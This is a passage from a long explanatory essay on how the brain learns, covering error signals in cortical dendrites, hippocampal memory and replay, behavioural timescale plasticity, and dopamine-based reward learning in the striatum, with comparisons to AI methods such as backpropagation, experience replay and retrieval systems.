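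An experimenter could look for the settling. After an animal learns the outcome, its neural activity should move towards the pattern it will later produce on its own, before its synapses have changed. Song and colleagues cite studies in which a delivery of juice quickly changed activity in the taste cortex and several other regions. That fits the theory, but almost any network with feedback would show the same change. It would be more convincing if the shift after one trial predicted the animal's neural activity early in the next trial, before the outcome arrives. Song and colleagues also fit the theory to behaviour from human and rat experiments on movement, fear and reward, and find that backpropagation cannot explain those results naturally.

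### Errors in the branches of a neuron

The cortex might also receive error signals in a separate part of the pyramidal cell, its most common type of neuron. Pyramidal cells have two main sets of dendrites, the branches that receive input. Basal dendrites spread out near the cell body and get much of their input from the senses or from lower areas. A long apical dendrite runs towards the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. If error signals arrive at the tuft, the cell could keep them apart from its ordinary input, and the cortex would not need separate phases for perceiving and learning.

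Many models of this kind use a rule like

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(u - \hat{u})\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$, $u$ is the voltage at the cell body and $\hat{u}$ is the voltage that the ordinary inputs would produce by themselves. Suppose those inputs would raise the cell to 8 millivolts above rest, but the tuft pulls it down to 7. The difference is −1, so every active input weakens in proportion to its activity. If the tuft adds nothing, nothing changes. The rule leaves open how the brain computes the signal at the tuft, so a theorist can combine it with feedback alignment, predictive coding or an approximation to backpropagation.

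Testing this in an animal is difficult because nobody knows what any particular neuron should do. A researcher who records from someone learning the piano can't tell which neurons should become more active. Harnett's laboratory avoided this problem by inventing a task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference in activity between the two groups, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. The experimenters therefore knew which group's activity moved the pattern toward the target and which group's moved it away.

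Six mice learned the task. The helpful neurons stayed about as active as they were at the start, while the harmful ones became less active. The team also filmed a calcium-sensitive dye in each neuron, both near the cell body and further out along the apical dendrite. The two places usually lit up together, but the dendrite was sometimes brighter or dimmer than expected from the cell body. This difference is the key measurement because it contains what the dendrite adds.

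While the pattern was moving towards the target, dendrites in the helpful group were relatively bright and those in the harmful group relatively dim. When it moved away, the relationship reversed. This happened in all six mice. It also held when the researchers used only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so it isn't just a by-product of the cells' output. If the brain broadcast one error signal to every neuron, the dendrites in both groups should have brightened and dimmed together.

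When the team then used light to switch on inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites, the neuron-specific signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. The laboratory published the study in *Nature* in February 2026, and Harnett told the McGovern Institute that it provided the first biological evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

The finding is important, but it doesn't show which algorithm the cortex uses. Feedback alignment, predictive coding and backpropagation all need neuron-specific signals, so the finding is mainly evidence against a single signal broadcast to every neuron. The dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was, which doesn't fit standard backpropagation. Signals from individual dendrites were also noisy. Even with the whole recorded population, a decoder could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials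 only 63% of the time after the outcome and 57% before it, when guessing would give 50%.

The evidence that the signals cause learning is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Switching on the inhibitory cells also made the neurons active less often, which might hurt learning by itself. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendrites may be helping the mouse steer the pattern from moment to moment instead of guiding changes in its synapses. They also don't know where the signals come from.

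### Several rules in one cell

All the methods so far assume that a neuron's synapses follow one rule. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found at least two. They followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On basal dendrites, the synapses that grew stronger tended to be ones that had been active when the neuron fired. On apical dendrites, they tended to be ones that had been active together with their neighbours on the same branch. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, while the apical ones strengthened as before.

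An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound and found that neurons in the auditory cortex then responded more strongly to it in their tufts but not in their basal dendrites.

If the feedback that carries errors arrives at the tuft, these results are a problem for the strict version of feedback alignment, in which return synapses never change. They also make the algorithm somewhat longer, though a programmer could still write both of a neuron's rules in a few lines. But nobody has explained what the second rule is for. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* presents this as the team's next question. The algorithm is difficult to copy without an answer, because the builder can't tell whether leaving the second rule out would matter.

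*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the connections between neurons. In this study from the Allen Institute and Google DeepMind, mice controlled a moving water spout with a single neuron in the motor cortex, and the researchers chose a new neuron each day. The mice learned within minutes. By the fortieth trial, the neuron's average response was 2.2 times as large as at the start, while most of its neighbours changed little.

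After each session the researchers stimulated 100 groups of ten neurons with light, one group at a time, and recorded which other neurons responded. They compared the responses across days to see how the influence of one neuron on another had changed. Pairs whose activity had become more correlated during learning also tended to have a stronger influence on each other afterwards. In the team's computer models this happened when synapses changed inside the motor cortex, but not when they changed only in the areas that send it input. The relationship was very weak, with a correlation of about 0.06 across 82,000 pairs, so it indicates where some of the learning takes place but explains little of what any given pair does.

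Daie and colleagues found the strongest changes among neurons that are active before a trial begins and seem to prepare the animal for it. They had expected learning to strengthen connections from neurons that are active late in a trial, when the spout moves. Small changes among the early neurons could have large effects later, so they are a sensible place for a credit assignment algorithm to make changes. But these neurons may simply be more changeable than others, for example because they get more of some chemical signal. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, and Daie and colleagues write that rival theories of learning have been difficult to tell apart because direct measurements of this kind are so scarce.

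### How well the rules work on harder problems

A learning rule that works on handwritten digits may fail on harder tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation, in which the network sends back desired activities instead of errors. They mostly used networks that could not copy one patch of weights to every position in the picture, since real neurons have no obvious way to do that. The methods worked on digits but did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

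Researchers have narrowed the gap since then. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues reported that feedback alignment does nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet if the return weights also learn and come to match the forward ones. So weight transport may be the easier part of the biological puzzle. Predictive coding long had trouble training very deep networks, but in 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks with more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks.

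Max and colleagues imitate real cortex more closely. Their simulated areas connect in roughly the proportions measured in the visual cortex of macaques, and learning is continuous, with no separate phases. Some pyramidal cells represent the world and others carry errors. In their simulations, models that compute errors inside dendrites did not scale beyond two areas, while their own scaled to many and performed about as well as ordinary artificial networks. However, the tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, a short memory test and recognising digits, all of which ordinary networks mastered long ago. The model also allows several dendrite layouts, one of which fits the Harnett laboratory's results, so those results are little help in deciding whether separate cells carry errors or dendrites compute them.

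If one of these projects proved that the cortex approximates backpropagation, neuroscientists would welcome the result, but AI developers would gain very little because they already have backpropagation. This is close to the position in Asterisk's essay. Understanding how the cortex learns would transform AI only if its algorithm differed from backpropagation in some useful way, or if its advantage came from something else, such as how the cortex is laid out or what errors it tries to reduce. Prospective configuration is a candidate for a usefully different algorithm, but so far the evidence for its advantages comes from small networks.

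### Columns that model whole objects

Credit assignment matters much less in Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes that each cortical column, a patch of cortex perhaps half a millimetre across, learns complete models of objects by itself. He estimates that humans have about 150,000 columns. Textbooks usually describe the cortex instead as a hierarchy, where low areas detect edges and only high areas recognise an object such as a coffee cup.

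In this theory, a column stores what it senses together with where on the object it senses it. A fingertip exploring a cup in the dark might first touch a smooth curved wall, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a ball. It then moves up and meets a rim, which rules out the ball, and moves sideways and meets a handle, which rules out the bowl. To do this, the column must track the fingertip's position relative to the object. Hawkins thinks it uses something like grid cells, which are neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

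Several fingers can identify an object faster than one. If one column has narrowed the object down to a cup or a bowl and another to a cup or a jug, combining the two lists leaves only the cup, without any further movement. Hawkins calls this voting. Learning is also simple, because a column only has to link a feature to a location, and no error has to pass back through many layers. New objects get new links, so learning them need not overwrite old links.

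The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit organisation that grew out of Numenta, is turning the theory into open-source software called Monty, after Mountcastle. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues at the project reported that Monty could recognise simulated household objects and work out which way they were turned. It learned from relatively little experience, and it learned new objects without forgetting earlier ones. Both are difficult to achieve with standard networks.

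But Monty's programmers built a lot into it. Its modules store explicit maps of points in three-dimensional space, and ordinary code keeps track of the sensor's position. A real column would have to do this with neurons. Brain scans have found grid-like signals in some parts of the human cortex, but nobody has shown that each column has the equivalent of grid cells. Hawkins also thinks that columns handle abstract subjects like mathematics or politics by moving through imaginary spaces in the same way, which Monty has not demonstrated. Its results show that the method works for recognising objects, but not that the cortex uses it or that it would lead to AGI.

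Researchers don't agree on what the repeating unit of the cortex is, either. Hawkins counts 150,000 columns, while *Foom & Doom 1* counts about 100 million much smaller units. Byrnes proposes a test for any theory of what these units do. If the theory were correct and complete, someone could program it and get a system that sees, speaks, reasons, makes scientific discoveries and runs companies. No theory comes close to passing, despite decades of work and, by his account, billions of dollars.

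A rule for credit assignment needs an error to work with, so even a perfect rule would leave a lot to discover. The bear gets its error from the world when it expects to hear the river and doesn't. Byrnes's test case is a founder who writes a business plan and finds out years later whether it was any good. Her frontal cortex must have been learning something useful while she wrote, but nobody knows what it was comparing to get an error.

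## How the hippocampus learns from single events

Backpropagation and its biological alternatives improve a network through many small changes, but an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole has to remember the place after one encounter. A network could learn this fast with a larger step size, but it would then overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

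Suppose a unit predicts danger by adding up the weights of the features present at a place. An animal meets a lion at a pool with rocks, water and reeds, so each of those features gets a weight of 1/3, and the predicted danger there is 1. A second pool has water, reeds and a tree. The tree has a weight of 0, so the predicted danger is 2/3, but the animal drinks there and nothing happens. The network corrects the whole error in one step by lowering the weights of water, reeds and tree by 2/9 each. The prediction for the second pool is now 0, which is correct, but the prediction for the lion's pool has dropped from 1 to 5/9.

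The damage to the old memory equals the new error times the overlap between the two places:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Some weights give the right answer for both pools, such as 0.6 for rocks, 0.2 each for water and reeds, and −0.4 for the tree. The network would find them by alternating between the two pools, but the animal can't safely keep going back to the one with the lion.

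Larger networks can do much worse. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes a memory test in which people learn word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". People who have mastered the second list still recall over half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a similar task to a network in 1989, it forgot almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

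McClelland and his co-authors then took a network that had already learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it also started to classify other animals, and to some extent plants, as flightless swimmers. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network learned them more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

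### Fast storage, slow learning and replay

They concluded that the brain needs two memory systems, an idea now known as complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus stores each event quickly and keeps it separate from other events. Later it reactivates the event many times, mixed in with other experiences. The cortex changes slightly each time, so the animal can keep learning about the lion's pool without going back.

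Learning slowly also has a statistical advantage for the cortex. If a network moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, the estimate becomes about as accurate as an average of twenty observations, whereas moving all the way would make it depend only on the latest one.

Much of the evidence comes from people and animals with brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain, a patient known as H.M. could not form lasting memories of events. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, while his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some other patients, the memory loss reached back 15 years or more. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance, but rats that lost it later did much better. If the memory had only been fading, a longer delay would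 have made their performance worse.

Recordings from rats also show replay. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) review experiments in which a resting or sleeping rat's place cells fired in the same order as on an earlier run, but about 20 times faster. When experimenters disrupted the bursts of activity that carry replay, the rats' memories consolidated less well.

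Replay favours rewarded places and sometimes joins pieces of different routes into a path the rat has never taken, so it isn't a faithful recording. Kumaran and colleagues think the bias is useful. For example, a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets a vicious one should give that dog more weight than each of the others. They also accept that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned, which the original theory did not stress.

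Researchers disagree about whether memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* compares the standard account with multiple trace theory, in which each act of recall stores another trace in the hippocampus and some memories may need the hippocampus for life. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) adds that part of consolidation happens inside single cells and regions, without any transfer. This dispute matters less for AI than for neurology, since a computer could keep its fast store forever. It would still need slow learning to find what the stored events have in common.

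### Keeping similar events apart

Because the damage to an old memory depends on overlap, giving similar events less similar codes can reduce it. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, and many think it happens in the dentate gyrus, the first stop for most signals entering the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues illustrate it with five inputs and ten units, where each unit responds only to a particular pair of inputs. The lion's pool then activates rocks–water, rocks–reeds and water–reeds, while the second pool activates water–reeds, water–tree and reeds–tree. The two pools now share one of their three active units instead of two. Units that need three features at once would remove the overlap completely.

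| What each unit detects | Overlap between the pools | Predicted danger at the second pool before any visit | Predicted danger at the lion's pool after a safe visit to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| A pair of features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| Three features | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The approach in the third row protects the memory perfectly, but it gives the animal no reason to be careful at the second pool, where reeds could hide another lion. A hippocampus working alone would generalise badly for the same reason.

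In rodents, about 200,000 neurons carry signals from the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, to roughly a million granule cells in the dentate gyrus. Only 0.5–1% of the granule cells respond to any one event. If each event activated a random 1% of them, two events would share about 1% of their active cells. Animals with damage to the dentate gyrus have trouble responding differently in two very similar environments, but not in two dissimilar ones. In *How connectivity rules and synaptic properties shape the efficacy of pattern separation*, Guzman, Schlögl and colleagues built a realistic full-scale simulation of the circuit, which separated patterns efficiently. Some neuroscientists still think the main job of the dentate gyrus is to bind different kinds of information about an event together.

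The next region, CA3, does the reverse. It recovers a whole memory from part of it, a process called pattern completion. Cells that are active during the same event strengthen their connections to one another. Suppose the lion memory uses cells 1, 2 and 3, and a cell fires when at least two of the cells connected to it are firing. When the animal sees the pool again, cells 1 and 2 become active. Cell 3 gets input from both, so it fires too, and the animal remembers the lion.

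Another memory that uses cells 3, 4 and 5 is not recalled, because cells 4 and 5 each get only one input, from cell 3. But if that memory used cells 2, 3 and 4, cell 4 would get inputs from both cells 2 and 3, and the animal would recall a blend of the two events. Completion therefore works well only if the codes are already fairly separate.

Byrnes bases one of his arguments for learning from scratch on pattern separation. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he imagines a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites from data such as unemployment and grocery prices. An engineer could mix the data in a huge number of fixed, random ways and train only the layer that reads the mixtures. Some mixtures would be useful by luck, and the trained layer would learn to rely on those. Most engineers would train both layers instead. But Byrnes suspects that sending errors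 back through several layers is hard for brains, so a random layer, which needs no training, could be a substitute.

If the mixing is random, the genome cannot specify in advance what any particular mixture will mean, so the layer that receives it has to learn from scratch. Byrnes thinks the same happens in the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells, and in layer 4 of many areas of the cortex. His evidence for randomness is mostly indirect. He points out that the genome is limited in size and that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure.

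This argument is good for the dentate gyrus and the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex. A commenter pointed out that it doesn't cover the motor cortex, which lacks a proper granular layer, and doubted that layer 4 connects randomly to the layers above it. Byrnes also claims randomness only within microscopic clusters. If a whole patch of granule cells combined signals about fast-approaching objects, the genome could connect the patch to a circuit for fleeing without specifying what each cell does. So evolution could still supply coarse instincts this way, though probably not detailed skills.

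### A learning rule that spans seconds

In the traditional account, a synapse changes only when the two neurons it connects fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually many times. A mouse running at 30 centimetres per second covers less than a centimetre in 20 milliseconds, so this rule is poor at linking a place with something that happens a second later. In 2017 experimenters reported a different rule, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), in CA1, the region that receives CA3's output.

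A CA1 cell gets input from CA3 cells that are active when the animal is at different places. Occasionally a signal from the entorhinal cortex sets off a plateau potential, a long-lasting voltage change in the CA1 cell's dendrites. Synapses that were active up to a few seconds before or after the plateau become stronger, and on the animal's next lap of the track, the cell fires around the place where the plateau occurred. An experimenter can produce the same result by injecting current into the cell.

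Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model the rule with eligibility traces, temporary marks that activity leaves at a synapse. Leaving out the weakening of synapses, the core of the rule is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, P\, e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is what remains of the trace at synapse $i$, and $P$ is 1 during a plateau and 0 otherwise. If the trace halved every second, an input active one second before the plateau would change half as much as one active during it. For a mouse running at 30 centimetres per second, that input comes from 30 centimetres back. At double the speed it comes from 60 centimetres back, so the new place field should be wider. The mice in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) did get wider fields when they ran faster. The fields also began before the point where the plateau occurred, so the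 cells fired in anticipation of it.

The rule can also weaken synapses, as Milstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*. A second plateau near the first moves the place field to the new spot. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* (2025), a second plateau far enough away adds a new field without changing the old one.

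There is good evidence that this plasticity creates place fields. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single CA1 cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the cells acquired stable fields there. *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning* (2025) extends the finding to responses unrelated to place. The chemistry is less clear. The enzyme CaMKII stays active after its triggering signal ends, which would make it a good candidate for the trace. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found severely impaired plasticity in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling.

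The rule appeals to AI builders because it is simple. A synapse needs only its own trace and one signal sent to the whole cell, so no error has to travel back through several layers. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (Wu and Maass, 2025) reduced the rule to synapses with two possible strengths and plateaus that arrive at random. The model could store a pattern after one presentation and recall it from a partial cue.

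However, "one-shot" refers to the individual cell. In the 2022 experiment, a place field typically appeared within a single lap, but only after the mouse had run about 23 laps on average, so the map as a whole took much longer to form.

Place fields are also unstable from day to day. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 2,511 neurons in ten mice for a week in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*. Only about 35% of the first day's place cells had the same field on the second day, and about 6% kept it for all seven days. Stable cells still accumulated, and by the end of the week they made up most of the map. But even these cells usually started each day with weak activity and needed a new plateau potential to fire strongly again. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the memory consists largely of a higher chance that a given cell will relearn a particular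 place. A programmer who wanted to copy this would have to guess whether the daily relearning is useful in itself or just compensates for synapses that don't last.

### From single events to maps

A rat that has explored a maze can take a shortcut it has never tried, so it must know how its separate memories fit together. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model that James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues published in 2020, explains this by storing the layout of a space separately from its contents. The model slowly learns rules about layout from many different environments, such as the rule that a step north, east, south and then west on any square grid leads back to the start. In a new room it only has to link each position to what is there, and the part that represents the hippocampus does this quickly. After three steps around a square, the model can predict what will be there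 after the fourth, even if it has never taken that step.

The trained model contains units that behave like the brain's place cells and grid cells. It also predicted that place cells keep some of their relationship to grid cells when an animal enters a new room, and existing recordings supported this. But the model worked in small worlds with clearly distinct positions, received each of its actions as an input, and learned its general rules by backpropagation. In 2022 Whittington, Behrens and a colleague found that the model is closely related to a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, if the transformer learns a suitable way of representing position. Under this theory, AI developers may therefore already have much of what the hippocampus does.

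Dileep George and colleagues started from a different problem in 2021, which is that many places look alike. Suppose an animal walks from a kitchen through a grey corridor to a garden, and on another day from a bedroom through an identical corridor to a bathroom. Someone who remembers only "grey corridor" can't tell what comes next. George's clone-structured graph has several hidden states, or clones, for each thing it can observe. It learns to use one clone for the corridor after the kitchen and another for the corridor after the bedroom, and the links between clones gradually form a map. (George now leads AGI research at Astera, which McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*.)

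In 2025 Weinan Sun and colleagues compared this type of model with the brains of mice learning two almost identical virtual tracks with rewards in different places. The mice's CA1 activity was similar on both tracks at first and became distinct as they learned. The clone model went through similar stages, while transformers and an older kind of network trained by gradient descent did not naturally develop such separate codes. This is some evidence that the hippocampus builds its maps differently from current AI. However, the clone model learned from many repeated sequences of simple symbols, so it doesn't explain how an animal could add a rich new experience to its map after having it only once.

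### Hippocampal ideas in AI

The best-known parallel in AI is experience replay. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games stored its recent moves and learned from random samples of them, so that a long run of similar situations could not dominate its training. When the developers turned replay off, the score fell from about 317 to 10 in Breakout and from about 1,089 to 373 in Space Invaders. Kumaran, quoted by Research & Development World, said that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the design. But Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992, three years before the theory was published, so engineers clearly didn't need the theory to come up with the method.

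Another approach is to give a network a separate memory. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer (2016) learned to write to and read from an external store. LLMs now often search a collection of documents instead and add relevant passages to their input. Researchers at Ohio State University published HippoRAG 2 in 2025. It links the concepts in the documents, then follows those links from the concepts in a question, much as CA3 completes a memory from a cue. It beat a leading conventional search method by about 7% on questions that required combining several facts. Earlier systems of this type had often done worse than ordinary search on simple factual questions.

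Google's Titans design, also from 2025, has a memory module that changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. Google reported that it did better than much larger models at finding and combining facts scattered through very long texts. The tests were different from HippoRAG 2's, so the results can't be compared directly. They also measure recall from text the system has been given, which is an easier problem than learning for months without damaging older skills.

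Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested for that damage more directly in 2025. They taught an LLM new facts, then checked how well it answered older questions. When they let all the weights change, its score on the older questions fell by 89%. When they changed only a few memory slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. The dentate gyrus may protect old memories in a similar way, by using a small and fairly distinctive set of cells for each event. But Lin's method picks slots by how unusual their activity is, not by whether a fact is worth remembering. A rat's hippocampus replays routes to reward more often than other routes, so its brain must somehow keep track of which experiences were good.

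## How the striatum learns from reward, and where reward comes from

Rewards usually arrive some time after the action that earned them. When a rat turns left at a junction, runs down a corridor and finds cheese, its brain has to make the earlier turn more likely next time. The founder with her business plan has the same problem with a delay of years. The striatum can handle at least the shorter delays. Neuroscientists understand learning in the striatum better than learning in the cortex, largely because computer scientists had already invented a method for the same problem.

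### Learning from a change in expectation

The method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, $V$, of how much reward it can still expect from each situation, or state. Whenever it moves from one state to the next, it calculates an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward it gets during the move, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

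$$V(\text{present state}) \leftarrow V(\text{present state}) + \alpha\delta.$$

In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the writer Brian Christian describes this as learning from changes in your own estimate instead of waiting for the reward. A chess player who suddenly sees that she is losing can learn from her last few moves without playing on to checkmate.

Suppose a light flashes at unpredictable moments, and after a short pause a monkey gets a juice reward of 1. The values of the light and the pause both start at 0, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Since nothing predicts the light, the time before it keeps a value of 0. On the first trial, the only error comes when the juice arrives and is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error when the light gives way to the pause is $0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, so the value of the light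 rises to 0.25 before that trial's juice arrives.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

By the tenth trial, nearly all of the error has moved from the juice to the light. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error when the juice was due is about $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

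### Dopamine as the error signal

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much this way. The neurons fired a burst when a monkey got juice without warning. Once the monkey learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue and hardly reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due. Dopamine therefore seemed to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets or newly expects and the reward it expected before.

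The table also predicts that the error should move through the pause before it reaches the light. Experimenters failed to see this for a long time, but in 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported such a gradual shift in mice.

Evidence also suggests that the signal causes learning. If one cue already predicts juice perfectly, an animal learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the juice produces no error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived. This created an artificial error, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

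Inside the striatum, the signal appears to change synapses through a three-factor rule. In a simple form,

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\delta\,e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is a temporary trace that synapse $i$ keeps if its input was active and the receiving cell responded. Those are two of the factors, and dopamine is the third. The rule resembles the one for place cells in the hippocampus, except that $\delta$ can be negative. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a rise in dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthens recently active inputs to striatal cells that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* adds that a drop in dopamine should weaken such synapses. Cells with the D2 receptor roughly do the reverse.

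The trace doesn't last long. In slices of mouse brain, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine enlarged a synapse only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. Juice that comes a minute later can't strengthen the synapse directly. But once the light has acquired a value, an action that turns on the light triggers dopamine immediately, so the animal can learn a long sequence of actions one step at a time.

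In the standard theory, a critic learns the values and an actor learns what to do, both from the same error. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* reviews evidence for this arrangement in mammals and birds, but says that nobody has fully worked out how the brain calculates the error.

Dopamine neurons may also carry more than an average. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal odds. A neuron that learns equally from good and bad surprises will settle on an expectation of 5. If it learns three times as much from good surprises, it will settle at 7.5, where the two kinds of correction cancel:

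$$3 \times (10 - 7.5) = 7.5.$$

A neuron with the opposite bias will settle at 2.5. A reward of 6 is then lower than the optimistic neuron's prediction and higher than the others', and together the neurons encode some information about the spread of possible rewards.

Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported this pattern in mice in 2020. The mice received rewards of seven sizes at random, and the size at which a neuron switched from signaling a worse-than-expected reward to signaling a better-than-expected one varied from cell to cell. This switching point correlated with how strongly each neuron responded to good and bad surprises, as the theory predicts. In 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues found that D1 cells in the striatum mostly encode the upper end of the reward range and D2 cells the lower end.

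### Whether the error is about reward

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the whole theory in 2022. They think animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a bell rings ten times and juice follows each time, and an experimenter adds ten more servings of juice without a bell. Juice still follows every bell, but a bell now comes before only half of the servings. In their model, called ANCCR, the share of servings preceded by a bell matters more than the share of bells followed by juice. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that dopamine in this model signals a causal association, and that the animal's memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are rare. An animal that gets juice once an hour would look much further back for the cause than one that gets it every minute.

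Jeong and colleagues ran a series of tests in mice and found that their model fitted the results better. For example, the dopamine response to sugar water delivered at random times grew with experience, although prediction errors should not grow when nothing new predicts the reward.

Qian and colleagues then tested the two theories by giving extra rewards, either with or without a different cue. The extra rewards weakened the animals' response to the original cue more when they came unannounced. This favours the forward-looking theory, because the backward-looking theory depends on the share of rewards that the original cue precedes, which is the same either way. But *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that an animal may treat the two cues as one kind of event. In that case, every announced reward still follows a cue of that kind, and the backward-looking theory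 can also explain the result. This is plausible, though the theory will be hard to refute if its proponents can choose which cues count as the same. If Jeong's group is right, the brain's best-understood learning algorithm differs from the one in the textbooks.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) first let rats learn that one neutral cue follows another, and only later paired a cue with reward. With no reward in the first stage, every $r$ and $V$ is 0, so temporal-difference learning gives an error of 0 throughout that stage. But dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well. This is a problem for the standard theory. As *The Dopamine Prediction Error* stresses,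 a cue in that theory acquires only a quantity of value, so the monkey would learn that the light is worth 1 without learning that it predicts juice.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that seems to be independent of reward. They trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. In the ventral striatum, at the bottom, dopamine tracked reward as usual. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse turned to one side, and making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect.

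The signal in the tail also shrank as the mice learned. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret it as an action prediction error, the gap between what the animal does and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse goes left after hearing low tones, and it had expected to do so with a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the probability rises to 0.6, so the error is 0.4 the next time the mouse goes left after those tones. To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. The same movement now came with more dopamine, as it should if the mouse no longer expected to make it.

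When they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to repeat that choice. Doing the same in the ventral striatum had no such effect. A rule like this forms habits whether they are good or bad. The team's computer model could not learn the task with this rule alone. The reward system had to find the right choices first, and the habit system then made them stable. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail learned more slowly and never got as good at the task. The striatum therefore probably needs at least two learning rules, as a cortical neuron does.

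### A simulation of the circuit

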